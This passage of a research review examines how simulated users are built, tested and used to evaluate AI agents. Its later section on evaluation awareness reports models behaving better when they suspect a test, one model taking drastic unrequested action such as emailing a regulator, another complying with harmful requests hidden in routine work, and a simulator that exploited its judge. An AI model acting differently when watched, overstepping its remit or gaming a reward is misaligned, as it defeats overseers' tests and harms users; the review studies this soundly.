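It is also hard to predict what would make pupils use a tutor more. In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened automatically instead of waiting for a click. The researchers detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) studied an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Nearly half of the pupils who worked alone never used it, despite having time set aside for it, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. Adults who encouraged pupils to use the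 tutor raised the average by only one to four minutes.

People also leave programmes and studies partway through. In the Tennessee trial, pupils left remedial maths when their scores improved, and by the final term 40% of those in the analysis were no longer scheduled for it. In the second year, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations across everyone in the chosen grades, but an estimated 0.14 for those who took part all year. A simulated pupil who attends every session can at best predict the 0.14, but a school that wants to know what the programme will do for all the pupils it enrols needs the 0.08.

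The researchers' analysis included the pupils who left, because excluding them would have made the comparison unfair. If the programme helps pupils catch up and leave, those who remain are the ones it helped least. In Bean and colleagues' trial, 101 people dropped out after being assigned to a group, but similar numbers left each group, so dropout probably didn't distort the comparison. The simulated patients always stayed until they had answered. *DischargeBench* counts a session as complete only after at least ten turns, when the chatbot has covered every required topic and both sides have said goodbye, whereas a real patient in a hurry might leave after three.

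### Effects outside the conversation

An AI tutor can also change what students do when they are not using it. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, ran a trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors at a US university. They compared sections of the same course and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and students' activity on the university's online learning system by 0.90. Grades fell more among students who were the first in their family to attend university.

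The estimate for grades depends partly on which courses are compared. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, according to Liu and colleagues' conference paper on the same trial. Online activity fell by a similar amount in both comparisons. One possible explanation is that students relied on having the tutor and did less of the coursework that would have taught them the material. A simulation of their conversations with the tutor could not show this, because simulated students do no coursework outside those conversations.

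AI tutors do not always have this effect. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. Learning improved, but course activity and satisfaction did not change. The two trials used different tools in different courses, so we can't tell which difference mattered. A tester who had asked simulated students only how satisfied they were would have missed the improvement, even if the simulated answers had matched the real students' exactly.

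## Testing and improving simulated users

Like satisfaction ratings, other measures of fidelity capture only part of how people behave. Researchers use six main kinds of test, and a simulator that does well on one can fail badly on another.

### Looking human

Blind tests ask a judge to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, showed 360 people a user's earlier messages and two possible next ones, one real and one simulated. In chatbot conversations, the judges picked the best simulator's message as the real one 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. People evidently judge partly by their own idea of how users write, and a model can fit that idea better than real users do.

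Software can be better than people at detecting simulated users. In one test in *MIMESIS*, a language model recognized even the least detectable of 13 simulators about 89% of the time. But a simulator can write in convincing shorthand and still ask for the wrong product, and neither a human nor a machine judge can notice that without knowing what the user wanted.

Another kind of test compares simulated messages with what real users wrote. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with an AI assistant on maths problems or documents. They scored simulators on how closely their messages resembled people's and how closely their ratings of assistants matched people's. When the simulators had a profile of each user's background and writing style, the rank correlation with people's ratings reached 0.7 on both tasks, where 1 would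 mean that simulators and people ranked everything in the same order. Rank correlation doesn't measure leniency, so it would stay the same if every simulated rating were two points too high.

Message similarity has a different weakness. A shopper shown a blue shirt might ask about the price or the size, but the test rewards only the question the real shopper asked. If a new agent replies differently from the original, the real shopper's next message may not make sense.

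### Matching populations and individuals

Tests of population patterns avoid this difficulty by comparing whole sets of conversations, as the User-Sim Index does with politeness and other habits. The comparison has to run in both directions. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) introduced a simulator called CUE and compared its writing style with that of people in 5,284 open-ended conversations. The study found that 81% of CUE's conversations were close in style to a human one, but only 69% of the human conversations were close to one of CUE's. If only the first figure were measured, a simulator that perfectly imitated one common type of person and left out everyone else would score 100%.

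A simulated population can also match real users on average even if its individual members are unfaithful. If two simulated customers swap goals, every average stays the same, but neither faithfully represents its real customer. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulated users stick to their role and purpose. In one test, the user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in role in only 39% of 2,000 cases and tried to answer its own question in the rest. In another test, the assistant suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o dropped its original question 29% of the time.

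Such tests need a record of what the user wanted, and they don't show whether the simulated users represent the right mix of people.

### Matching the agent's success

Outcome calibration tests the agent's success instead of the user's behaviour, so a simulator can match the human success rate even if the agent fails for different reasons. Kantharuban and Mueller used 483 human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' customer-service study as their reference, and classified each failure as the fault of the agent, the user or the environment. One simulator combined GPT-5.4 Mini with profiles made by the method in *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026). With this simulator, the agent's success rate was within 5 points of the human figure, but the share of failures that were the user's fault was off by 38 points. A developer who studied those failures would be misled about why the agent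 fails with real customers.

A simulated user can seem human and still give a wrong estimate of the agent's success rate. GPT-5.4 Mini was harder to tell from people with the personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* than with any other method tested on that model. But its estimate of the agent's success rate was off by 22 points, compared with 9 when it had no persona.

Even a well-calibrated simulator has been checked only against agents that people have used, but a developer usually wants to test a new agent, which may behave quite differently.

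### A deliberately bad shop assistant

Google's *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) tests how simulated users react to an unfamiliar agent. It describes more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. The researchers randomly assigned each request to a good assistant or a bad one, without telling the participants. The bad one misread keywords, strayed off topic and used a deliberately degraded search engine. Afterwards, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how satisfied and frustrated they had been at each turn.

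The researchers then built three simulators with Google's Gemini models. One had only written instructions about how to behave. Another received examples of similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. In the key test, which Google calls counterfactual validation, the simulators learned only from conversations with the good assistant and then talked to the bad one.

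The simulator given only instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient. The other two became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people had. But a classifier trained to spot simulated conversations still recognized nearly all of them, partly by their flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking.

The test can miss errors in how strongly a simulated shopper reacts, such as becoming only half as frustrated as a real one. It also covers just one kind of bad assistant. The human participants used for comparison may have been more patient than ordinary shoppers, because they were paid contractors who knew they were using a prototype that might work poorly.

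### Ten ways to sabotage a simulated user

In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues evaluated tests of simulated users. They replayed real people's sessions with AI agents that build things such as web apps, games and designs. In each replay, GPT-5.6 Terra played the original user, working from a profile of that user's goal, requirements and manner. They then deliberately made the simulated user worse in ten different ways and checked whether its scores fell.

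| Sabotage | What changed |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | The user excuses one agent's errors and praises it more warmly |
| Grudge | Dissatisfaction with the original agent becomes a permanent trait |
| Approving broken work | The user accepts results with errors or missing parts |
| Stopping early | The conversation ends before the user can ask for corrections |
| Front-loading | The user states later requirements in the opening messages |
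| Wrong goal | The user wants a different but plausible product |
| Lost requirements | The profile omits the user's firm requirements |
| Changed manner | The user writes in a contrasting style |
| Technical help | The user diagnoses the agent's bugs and suggests fixes |
| Changed language | The user switches language after the first message |

A set of tests detected a sabotage if at least one of its measures reliably scored the sabotaged conversations lower than the intact ones. SimulatorArena detected six of the ten, and so did *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which replays developers' sessions with coding agents. VISTA detected five. None of the three detected favouritism, even though favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks.

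Their combined scores were even higher for users told to approve broken work. When every conversation in a set was altered in this way, VISTA's best measure ranked the unaltered set higher only about 1% of the time. This is probably because VISTA checks whether users contradict their profiles, and a user who approves everything has few chances to do so.

Intact simulated users can also approve work they should reject. In one session, a real user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the logo and banner as image files, while another only supplied prompts for making them with a different AI tool. The simulated user called both agents' work "perfect".

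### Testing at three levels

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose an alternative that scores simulators at three levels. The ranking score measures whether simulated users put agents in the right order. A language model labels each of the user's reactions, and the agent's satisfaction total is

satisfaction = acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections

The researchers divide this by the number of reactions, rank the agents by the result, and compare that ranking with one based on real users. The formula counts every stop in the agent's favour, so it treats a user who leaves in disgust as satisfied.

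The population score compares simulated users with real ones on their actions, message lengths, reactions to errors, and the share of information that comes from the user rather than the agent. The individual score measures whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, requirements, writing style and standards. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a low score on any level reduces it sharply.

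This set of tests caught all ten sabotages, but that result overstates how well the tests work. The researchers designed them after seeing what the others had missed, and the larger number of measures gave more chances to catch something. Tests that detect a sabotage on average may also be unable to tell which conversations were sabotaged. The best measure for judging individual conversations, when set strictly enough to let through 5% of the sabotaged ones, let through only 10% of the intact ones.

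Intact simulated users talked for longer than real ones, so sabotaging them by cutting their conversations short made the population look more realistic. The sabotage showed up in none of the population measures, only in checks of individual requirements.

They then scored six simulators on 351 real sessions, with nine agents in the ranking test.

| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
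|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with profiles | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with profiles | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with profiles | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's method | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led on all three levels. SimulatorArena's method ranked the agents most accurately, although its simulated users were less faithful to individuals than Sonnet 5's. It put 30 of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the right order (a rank agreement of 0.67), while Sonnet 5 put 26 in the right order (0.44). A difference of four pairs among only nine agents is weak evidence that one method ranks agents better.

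The individual scores also favour the researchers' own profile-based simulators. Their profiles listed requirements and preferences from the same sessions that the tests checked, while MIMESIS received only a goal and the agent's text.

### Profiles from real conversations

The simplest way to make simulated users more realistic is to write better instructions, but models tend to overdo them. *MIMESIS*, by Zhu and colleagues, found that handwritten directions produced exaggerated behaviour that varied from model to model. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt to make customers less cooperative, the new prompt also worsened calibration.

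RealUserSim takes real conversations with ChatGPT, extracts a behavioural profile from each, and puts it in the simulator's prompt, without training the model. In Kantharuban and Mueller's comparison, this made GPT-5.4 Mini much harder to distinguish from people, but usually made estimates of the agent's success rate less accurate.

*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines user profiles with rules based on 16,000 real sessions. In those sessions, 75.9% of users sent more than one message, and 38.7% of these users explicitly corrected the agent. To build a profile, PersonaForge has a language model read a real request and infer who might have made it, including the person's occupation, personality type, technical skill and field of knowledge. It then invents a situation and memories so that the simulated user can answer consistently if the agent asks for details. The rules require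 the simulated user to write short messages, ask one question at a time, and check the agent's figures and code. Software flags messages of more than 1,500 characters, because 99.2% of real follow-up messages are shorter and a long one often means that the simulated user has started doing the agent's job.

Lv and colleagues measured the benefit by training agents on 6,300 of the resulting conversations. Overall scores rose by 4.1% for one model and 15.7% for another, but the test conversations also came from simulated users, so the gains don't show that PersonaForge's users are more like real people. PersonaForge's conversations averaged 9.3 user messages, compared with 25.8 in the real sessions with more than one message.

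CUE (Calibrated User Embeddings) learns to write user profiles from about 170,000 conversations. For each conversation, a language model compares what the person wrote with what four ordinary simulators would have written at the same points, and with other people's conversations. It turns the differences into commands that describe how this person behaves. CUE then learns to compress a conversation into an embedding and turn the embedding into such commands. The commands go into the prompt of whichever model plays the user, along with eight examples from similar conversations. CUE can also generate new embeddings to create users who aren't based on any particular person.

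The training used no information about whether agents had succeeded, so calibration is a fair test of CUE. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between an agent's success rate with each of three models playing the customer and its 61% success rate with people.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | 45 | 22 | 34 |
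| RealUserSim | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

CUE was at least as well calibrated as the other profile methods with all three models. Compared with using no profile, however, it clearly improved calibration only for Gemini and worsened it for Llama. A small model may struggle to follow the profile and the task at once. The comparison also wasn't perfectly even, because CUE's prompts included example messages and RealUserSim's didn't. The researchers removed RealUserSim's examples because they came from the same conversations that the simulators were replaying.

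### Models trained on users' messages

Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM, to write as a user would, rather than instructing an assistant to act like one. They took 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarize in general terms what each user wanted. UserLM learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker when the user had left. Training worked better when it started from a model without post-training than from one already trained as an assistant.

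UserLM-8B, the larger of two versions, predicted real users' words much better than prompted assistants did. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options at each step, was 7.4 on conversations from a separate collection, compared with 20.8 for the best prompted assistant. It was also better at ending conversations when real users had, scoring 63.5 out of 100 to GPT-4o's 1.4. In the tests that GPT-4o often failed, UserLM-8B kept to its role and purpose in about 94% of cases.

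Naous and colleagues then had simulated users ask a GPT-4o assistant to solve maths and programming problems. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user, but only 57.4% with UserLM-8B. The researchers regard the lower figure as more realistic, but no people attempted the same tasks, so it's unclear which figure is closer to the assistant's score with real users. UserLM-8B also left out more of the necessary information than GPT-4o did and often added extra requirements, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Some of the assistant's additional failures may therefore come from faulty requests.

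*Flipping the Dialogue* gives mixed evidence on whether better assistants make worse simulators. It compared two pairs of assistants prompted to act as users: a smaller and a larger Llama, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. In each pair, the larger model scored higher on three of six measures and lower on the other three, sometimes by tiny margins. The paper's abstract states that better assistants make worse simulators, which is stronger than these results support. Its discussion claims only that stronger assistants are not necessarily better simulators, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results for 31 models. Capability clearly helps in some tests. On RealUserSim's measure of fidelity, which *MIMESIS* used to compare simulators, Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6 out of 100 and the small Qwen3-8B scored 44.4.

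### Why UserLM did badly with customers

In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service study, UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the user. Agents succeeded less often with it than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its difficulty following complicated instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

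This is consistent with the original results because the two studies tested different skills. UserLM learned from general summaries of what people wanted from ChatGPT, but a τ-bench customer has to state many details and conditions accurately, which a model can fail to do even if it writes like a real user.

How testers set up the model may also matter a great deal. Two studies tested UserLM with the same agent and customer-service tasks from the same benchmark. Kantharuban and Mueller found a gap of 39 points between the agent's success with UserLM and with people. Zhou and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.14, which means their overall gap was at most 14 points. A developer who wants to use UserLM to test a customer-service agent would need to check the exact set-up against people first.

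### Training with rewards

A model that learns to reproduce one real reply at a time gets no credit for a different but equally plausible one. Wang and colleagues reward it for being mistaken for the user instead. Their simulator, based on Qwen3-8B, sees the user's earlier conversations, a summary of the user's character, and the current conversation. After some training on real replies, it writes several replies of its own. A larger model compares each with the real one and gives a score *s* from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be the human one, to 7, if the simulated reply does. The reward is

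reward = [min(*s*, 5) − 1] / 6

With the cap at 5, the simulator gains nothing by seeming much more human than the actual person. In early experiments without the cap, the simulator learned to exploit the judge.

In the blind test with 360 people, this training raised the rate at which judges picked the simulated reply from 49% to 57% for chatbot conversations, and from 41% to 50% for Reddit discussions. Rewarding similarity to the real reply worked about as well on Reddit (52%) but not in chatbot conversations (50%). The judges saw only single replies, so the test didn't measure whether the simulator would behave realistically throughout a conversation with an agent.

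*MIMESIS* uses a longer process. Its simulator first learned to predict users' messages from 21.2 million examples. It then studied 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies, and learned to write a private thought before each message. Finally, it trained on 24 tasks with rewards. One task rewarded 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, or adding requirements after the agent had made progress. The reward for this task was

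reward = (2 × expression + 1.5 × timing + naturalness + 0.5 × consistency) / 5

Expression measures whether the behaviour occurs, and consistency measures whether the user sticks to the facts of the case. Announcing the behaviour instead of showing it halves the simulator's reward. At the start, the larger version did this in 41% of conversations, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...".

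That larger version, MIMESIS-9B, scored 94.0 on RealUserSim's fidelity measure, 13.4 points above Claude Opus 5. Training on awkward behaviour contributed only 1.7 points to that score, but it raised the model's score on a version of the User-Sim Index without survey answers from 73.9 to 80.2. With nine unfamiliar simulators, agents trained with MIMESIS-9B scored higher on average than agents trained with GPT-5.5 (29.5 versus 26.1), but the researchers did not test those agents with people.

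A simulator can match such patterns and still imitate individual users poorly. In Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' comparison, MIMESIS-9B tied for second on population patterns but came last on faithfulness to individuals.

### Whether MIMESIS beats the human reference

*MIMESIS* also reports an ECE of 0.069 for its 9B simulator on τ-bench, below the 0.081 it lists for people. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the simulator predicts the agent's success with one group of people better than another group of people does.

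The comparison is unreliable because the two figures seem to involve different agents. *MIMESIS* names GPT-5.5 as its agent, but its human ECE and its human success rate of 63.6% are exactly the figures that Zhou and colleagues obtained with the older GPT-5.2. Unless *MIMESIS* names the wrong agent, it compares GPT-5.5's success with simulated users to GPT-5.2's success with people.

That would favour simulators that make tasks too hard. Suppose GPT-5.5 would succeed with people 10 percentage points more often than GPT-5.2 did. A perfect simulator would reproduce this improvement and so get an ECE of at least 0.10, worse than 0.069. The best score would go to a simulator that made tasks hard enough to cancel out the agent's improvement. The same problem could explain why GPT-5.5 has an ECE of 0.188 as a simulated user in *MIMESIS*, while most general-purpose models in the original study scored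 0.125 or less.

Even if the agent were the same, a simulator could beat 0.081 without being superhuman, because part of that figure is random noise. Averaging several simulated runs removes some of the noise and can lower the ECE without making the simulated users more realistic. Settling the question would require having people do the same tasks with GPT-5.5.

### Profiles that preserve the old agent's mistakes

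A profile written from a finished conversation may reflect the agent's behavior as well as the user's personality. If the agent kept making mistakes and the user complained, the profile may list "critical" as a personality trait. The simulated user will then complain even when a new agent makes no mistakes. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues based the grudge in their sabotage study on this problem, citing *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026).

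The complaint has two causes, the user's temperament and the agent's behaviour. A tester wants to change the agent while keeping the temperament the same. But if the profile doesn't separate these causes, reusing it also preserves some effects of the old agent.

Suppose that 20% of users always complain and the other 80% complain only when the agent makes a mistake. The old agent makes a mistake in half of its conversations, so 60% of users complain (20% + 0.5 × 80%). Their profiles all describe them as critical. A new agent makes mistakes in only 10% of conversations. With real users, complaints would fall from 60% to 28% (20% + 0.1 × 80%). In the simulation, the 60% with critical profiles always complain, and the other 40% complain when the agent makes a mistake. Simulated complaints therefore fall only from 80% to 64%, which is half of the real improvement.

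The same mixing can make a simulator look better than it is. If a profile contains traces of how the original conversation ended, the simulated user may copy that outcome instead of predicting it. Kantharuban and Mueller trained CUE to leave out information about tasks and outcomes, but they acknowledge that some may remain. Any remaining information probably doesn't explain CUE's good calibration with Gemini, because newly generated users, who have no original conversation, produced the same 12-point gap.

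One way to reduce the problem is to build profiles from information collected before the user meets the agent. Park and colleagues' interviews qualify, as do the requests that PersonaForge works backwards from. UserLM's summaries don't, because GPT-4o wrote them from the whole conversation, which may include requirements the user thought of only after seeing the assistant's replies.

ConvApparel randomly assigned users to a good or a bad assistant, so the two groups had similar temperaments on average, and the difference in their frustration can be attributed to the assistant. A simulator whose profiles reflect an old agent's mistakes would show too small a difference in frustration between the two assistants. A tester could detect this by comparing the simulated difference with the one among people.

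## Drawing conclusions about agents from imperfect simulated users

Testers often use simulated users to compare agents, and the comparison can still be valid despite a large error if the error is the same for every agent. A user profile that preserves an old agent's mistakes doesn't meet this condition, because it distorts the old agent's result and the new agent's by different amounts.

An agent's result in a simulated test is its result with people plus the simulator's error:

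*S*(*a*) = *H*(*a*) + *b*(*a*)

Here *S*(*a*) is agent *a*'s success rate with simulated users, *H*(*a*) is its success rate with people on the same tasks, and *b*(*a*) is the error for that agent. The simulated difference between agents A and B is therefore

*S*(A) − *S*(B) = [*H*(A) − *H*(B)] + [*b*(A) − *b*(B)]

If the simulator adds ten points to the success rates of both agent A and agent B, the errors cancel and the measured difference between the agents is correct. But suppose A succeeds in 64% of conversations with people and B in 60%, and the simulator adds 6 points to A and 14 to B. In the test, A scores 70% and B scores 74%, so a developer who trusts the result will release the worse agent.

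Running more simulated conversations won't correct a simulated user's bias, and training the model on more data may not either. Yang (2026) proves in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* that, under stated assumptions, a given class of model settles at a fixed bias however much data it learns from.

The errors in simulated ratings can also differ between agents. In the YouTube session that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues replayed, the simulated user praised two agents equally even though only one had delivered the images, so its error was larger for the agent that had not.

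### How large a lead has to be

A test with simulated users ranks two agents in the wrong order when the errors in their scores favour the worse agent by more than the better agent's real lead. A developer who has tested several earlier agents with both people and simulated users can estimate how much this error varies between agents. If its standard deviation was 4 points, the difference between two agents' errors has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points (4 × √2). A simulated lead of 4 points is then weak evidence of which agent is better, while a lead of 12 is fairly good evidence, provided that the new agents resemble the earlier ones.

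Simulations of experiments on people show a similar pattern. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of language models in place of research participants. It cites work by Manning and colleagues (2024) in which simulations predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects and failed on two of the smaller ones. Hullman and colleagues conclude that a simulated ranking is coarser than it seems, and that only human data can show how much coarser.

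A simulator's errors sometimes cancel out when two results are compared. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites Kirk and colleagues (2026) for the finding that the responses of participants and their simulated twins changed at similar rates. A simulator like that could be wrong about the level of an outcome and still be right about a change in it.

Even a simulator that treats all agents alike can misstate their success rates by different amounts. Suppose its users are easier to serve than real people, which doubles every agent's odds of success. An agent that succeeds with 50% of real people will score 67% in simulation, and one that succeeds with 90% will score 95%. The simulator ranks the two agents correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 28.

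### Agents that rely on users to volunteer information

Simulated users who disclose information prematurely help some agents more than others. Suppose that a task depends on one detail, which a share *v* of users mention unasked, and that an agent asks for it in a share *q* of the remaining conversations. The agent gets the detail in a share *v* + (1 − *v*)*q* of all conversations, so the simulator's error is

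error = (*v*ₛ − *v*ₕ)(1 − *q*)

where *v*ₛ and *v*ₕ are the shares of simulated and human users who volunteer the detail. If 80% of simulated users do so but only 30% of people, an agent that asks 95% of the time gains 2.5 points from the simulation. One that asks half the time gains 25.

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how differently agents react when information goes missing. Before the simulated customer's replies reached the agent, a program replaced each sentence with the word "inaudible" at a fixed probability. The simulated customer was not shown which sentences the agent had missed. The table shows how often a small Qwen model completed τ²-bench's shop tasks after different kinds of training.

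| Agent's training | Success with complete replies (%) | 20% chance of losing each sentence | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 |
| With complete replies | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 |
| With a 20% chance of loss | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 |
| With a 40% chance of loss | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

With the heavier loss, the untrained agent's score fell by 14.7 points, while the score of the agent trained with a 20% chance of loss fell by only 4.9. The untrained agent was 1.6 points ahead with complete replies but 8.2 points behind with the heavier loss. The 1.6-point lead could easily be luck. The difference between the two drops is harder to dismiss as luck, and unequal errors like this can reverse a ranking. No people took part, so the results don't show which condition is closest to real customers.

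A tester can't identify the robust agents by counting their questions alone. On a second benchmark, about booking restaurants, hotels and trains, Bao and colleagues told agents that replies might be incomplete. The agents then asked five times as often after a loss, but the untrained agent's success rose by only 1.9 points and the trained agent's fell by 1.2. One request at the right moment recovered far more than a request after every loss. Missing sentences also differ from reticence, because an agent that questions a reticent customer does receive the answer.

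### Agents trained on simulated users

Developers also train agents on simulated users, rewarding conversations that go well. An agent can then learn habits that work only on that simulator. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary model told to role-play a user, and another was a version of the same model that the researchers had fine-tuned on real users' messages to ChatGPT.

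Two judge models scored each conversation, and their scores served as the reward. The researchers then paired each assistant with simulators used in its training and with new ones. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained on role-play | Trained on the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
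| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at every turn. They preferred the assistant trained on role-play to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, indistinguishable from no preference. They preferred the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained on role-play 57.3% of the time.

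A developer who tested with the role-play simulator would therefore have seen a 20-point improvement that people didn't notice. The simulator also showed a tie between two assistants, although people could tell them apart and the other two simulators showed a gap of almost ten points. This is a good reason to keep at least one simulator out of training and only test with it.

Testing with a separate simulator doesn't remove the problem. The assistant trained on role-play also gained about 12 points with simulators that weren't used in its training, and people didn't notice that improvement either. It had probably adapted to the judges as well as to the simulated users, and every test used the same judges.

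More realistic role-play helped somewhat. On a benchmark made from real conversations, the assistant trained on plain role-play beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting each simulated conversation with a real user's message raised this to 59.9%, and adding personas raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4% of the time. Using a larger model for the role-play brought no clear gain. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was greatest in creative writing and not detectable in maths and coding, where success depends less on the user. An agent that issues refunds may fall in between, but Suh and colleagues did not test one.

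Tests with simulated users can understate, as well as overstate, how well an agent will do with real ones. In *UserRL* (2025), models trained on simulated users tended to do better with real users than with simulated ones. The real users were five doctoral students in computer science, who sometimes dropped hints despite instructions not to give away the answers.

### Agents that recognize a test

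An agent may behave differently when it recognizes that a user is simulated. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures whether a model mentions a test in its reasoning or replies without being asked, which is called unprompted awareness. It also measures prompted awareness, which is whether the model can identify the test when asked.

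Suppose agent A misleads 10% of customers in ordinary conversations but only 2% when it identifies the conversation as a test, and it recognizes 80% of simulated users. Its rate in testing will be 3.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%). Agent B misleads 5% of customers whether or not it identifies the conversation as a test. B looks worse in testing, although it misleads real customers half as often.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect a test. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning tests, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a test and in 39%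 of the others. This gap may exist because the model mentioned tests mostly in tasks that were easy to refuse anyway. In one episode, it suspected a test and guessed that refusing might be correct, but still followed the dangerous instruction.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside organization that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model's output so often referred to being tested.

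How much simulated users contribute to this awareness is less clear. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort its own conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of live ChatGPT conversations. They also replayed real conversations up to a user's message and had the model write a new reply. It labelled 5.12% of these as tests. Using real users' messages therefore removes most of the clues, but the conventional evaluations included exam questions and coding exercises, many of which were recognisable as tests from their format alone.

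Replays are also a limited substitute for simulated users, because the real user can't respond to the new reply. Williams and colleagues used them to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but one was 21 times too low, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the replay software and the live system.

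Two other experiments suggest that a test's realism depends more on its surroundings than on its users' wording. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes a generator whose user messages were hard to tell from real ones. Giving it to Petri, a program in which one model audits another by playing the user and inventing the tools' responses, did not make whole audits more realistic. In the other experiment, Anthropic gave the auditing model real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The share of comparisons in which a judge model picked the audit as more realistic than a real conversation rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

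### Whether more realistic tests change behaviour

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether realism changes what agents do. At each step of a Petri audit, the auditing model wrote several versions of its next message or tool response, and a copy of the agent under test criticized them and chose the most realistic. The researchers then measured how often the agent judged an audit more realistic than a real conversation, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

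This share rose for all four agents tested: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (10% to 26%), Gemini 3.5 Flash (14% to 23%), Claude Opus 4.8 (2% to 7%) and GPT-5.5 (1% to 6%). The figures depend on the procedure. *Measuring eval awareness* found that judges favour whichever transcript they see second, by 30 to 43 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the judge.

In the more realistic audits, concerning behaviour increased in the two Claude models and Gemini but decreased in GPT-5.5, although the audits had become longer, more gradual and less blatant for all four. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the original audits was mostly drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing when no human was available. That situation never arose in the realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the harm was stated openly in the original audits, but it went along with harmful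 requests that were part of routine work in the realistic ones. The less realistic test therefore made GPT-5.5 look worse and Sonnet 4.6 look better, so the errors would not cancel out when comparing the two models.

This doesn't prove that the agents behaved differently because they no longer suspected a test. The requests in the realistic audits were also different, and an agent that knows it is in a test can still refuse a blunt request but comply with a subtle one. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, the team's own summary, notes that reducing awareness has increased misbehaviour in Claude models, while lower awareness has been associated with less concerning behaviour in some others. Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much realism reduces awareness that a model doesn't express. To isolate the effect of simulated users, researchers would have to keep the request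 the same and change only how human the user seems.

### Correcting the result with a human sample

A tester who can afford some sessions with people can use them to correct the simulation. The method, prediction-powered inference, needs both a human result and a simulated result for a small set of cases, plus simulated results for a much larger set. Hullman and colleagues give the estimate of an average as

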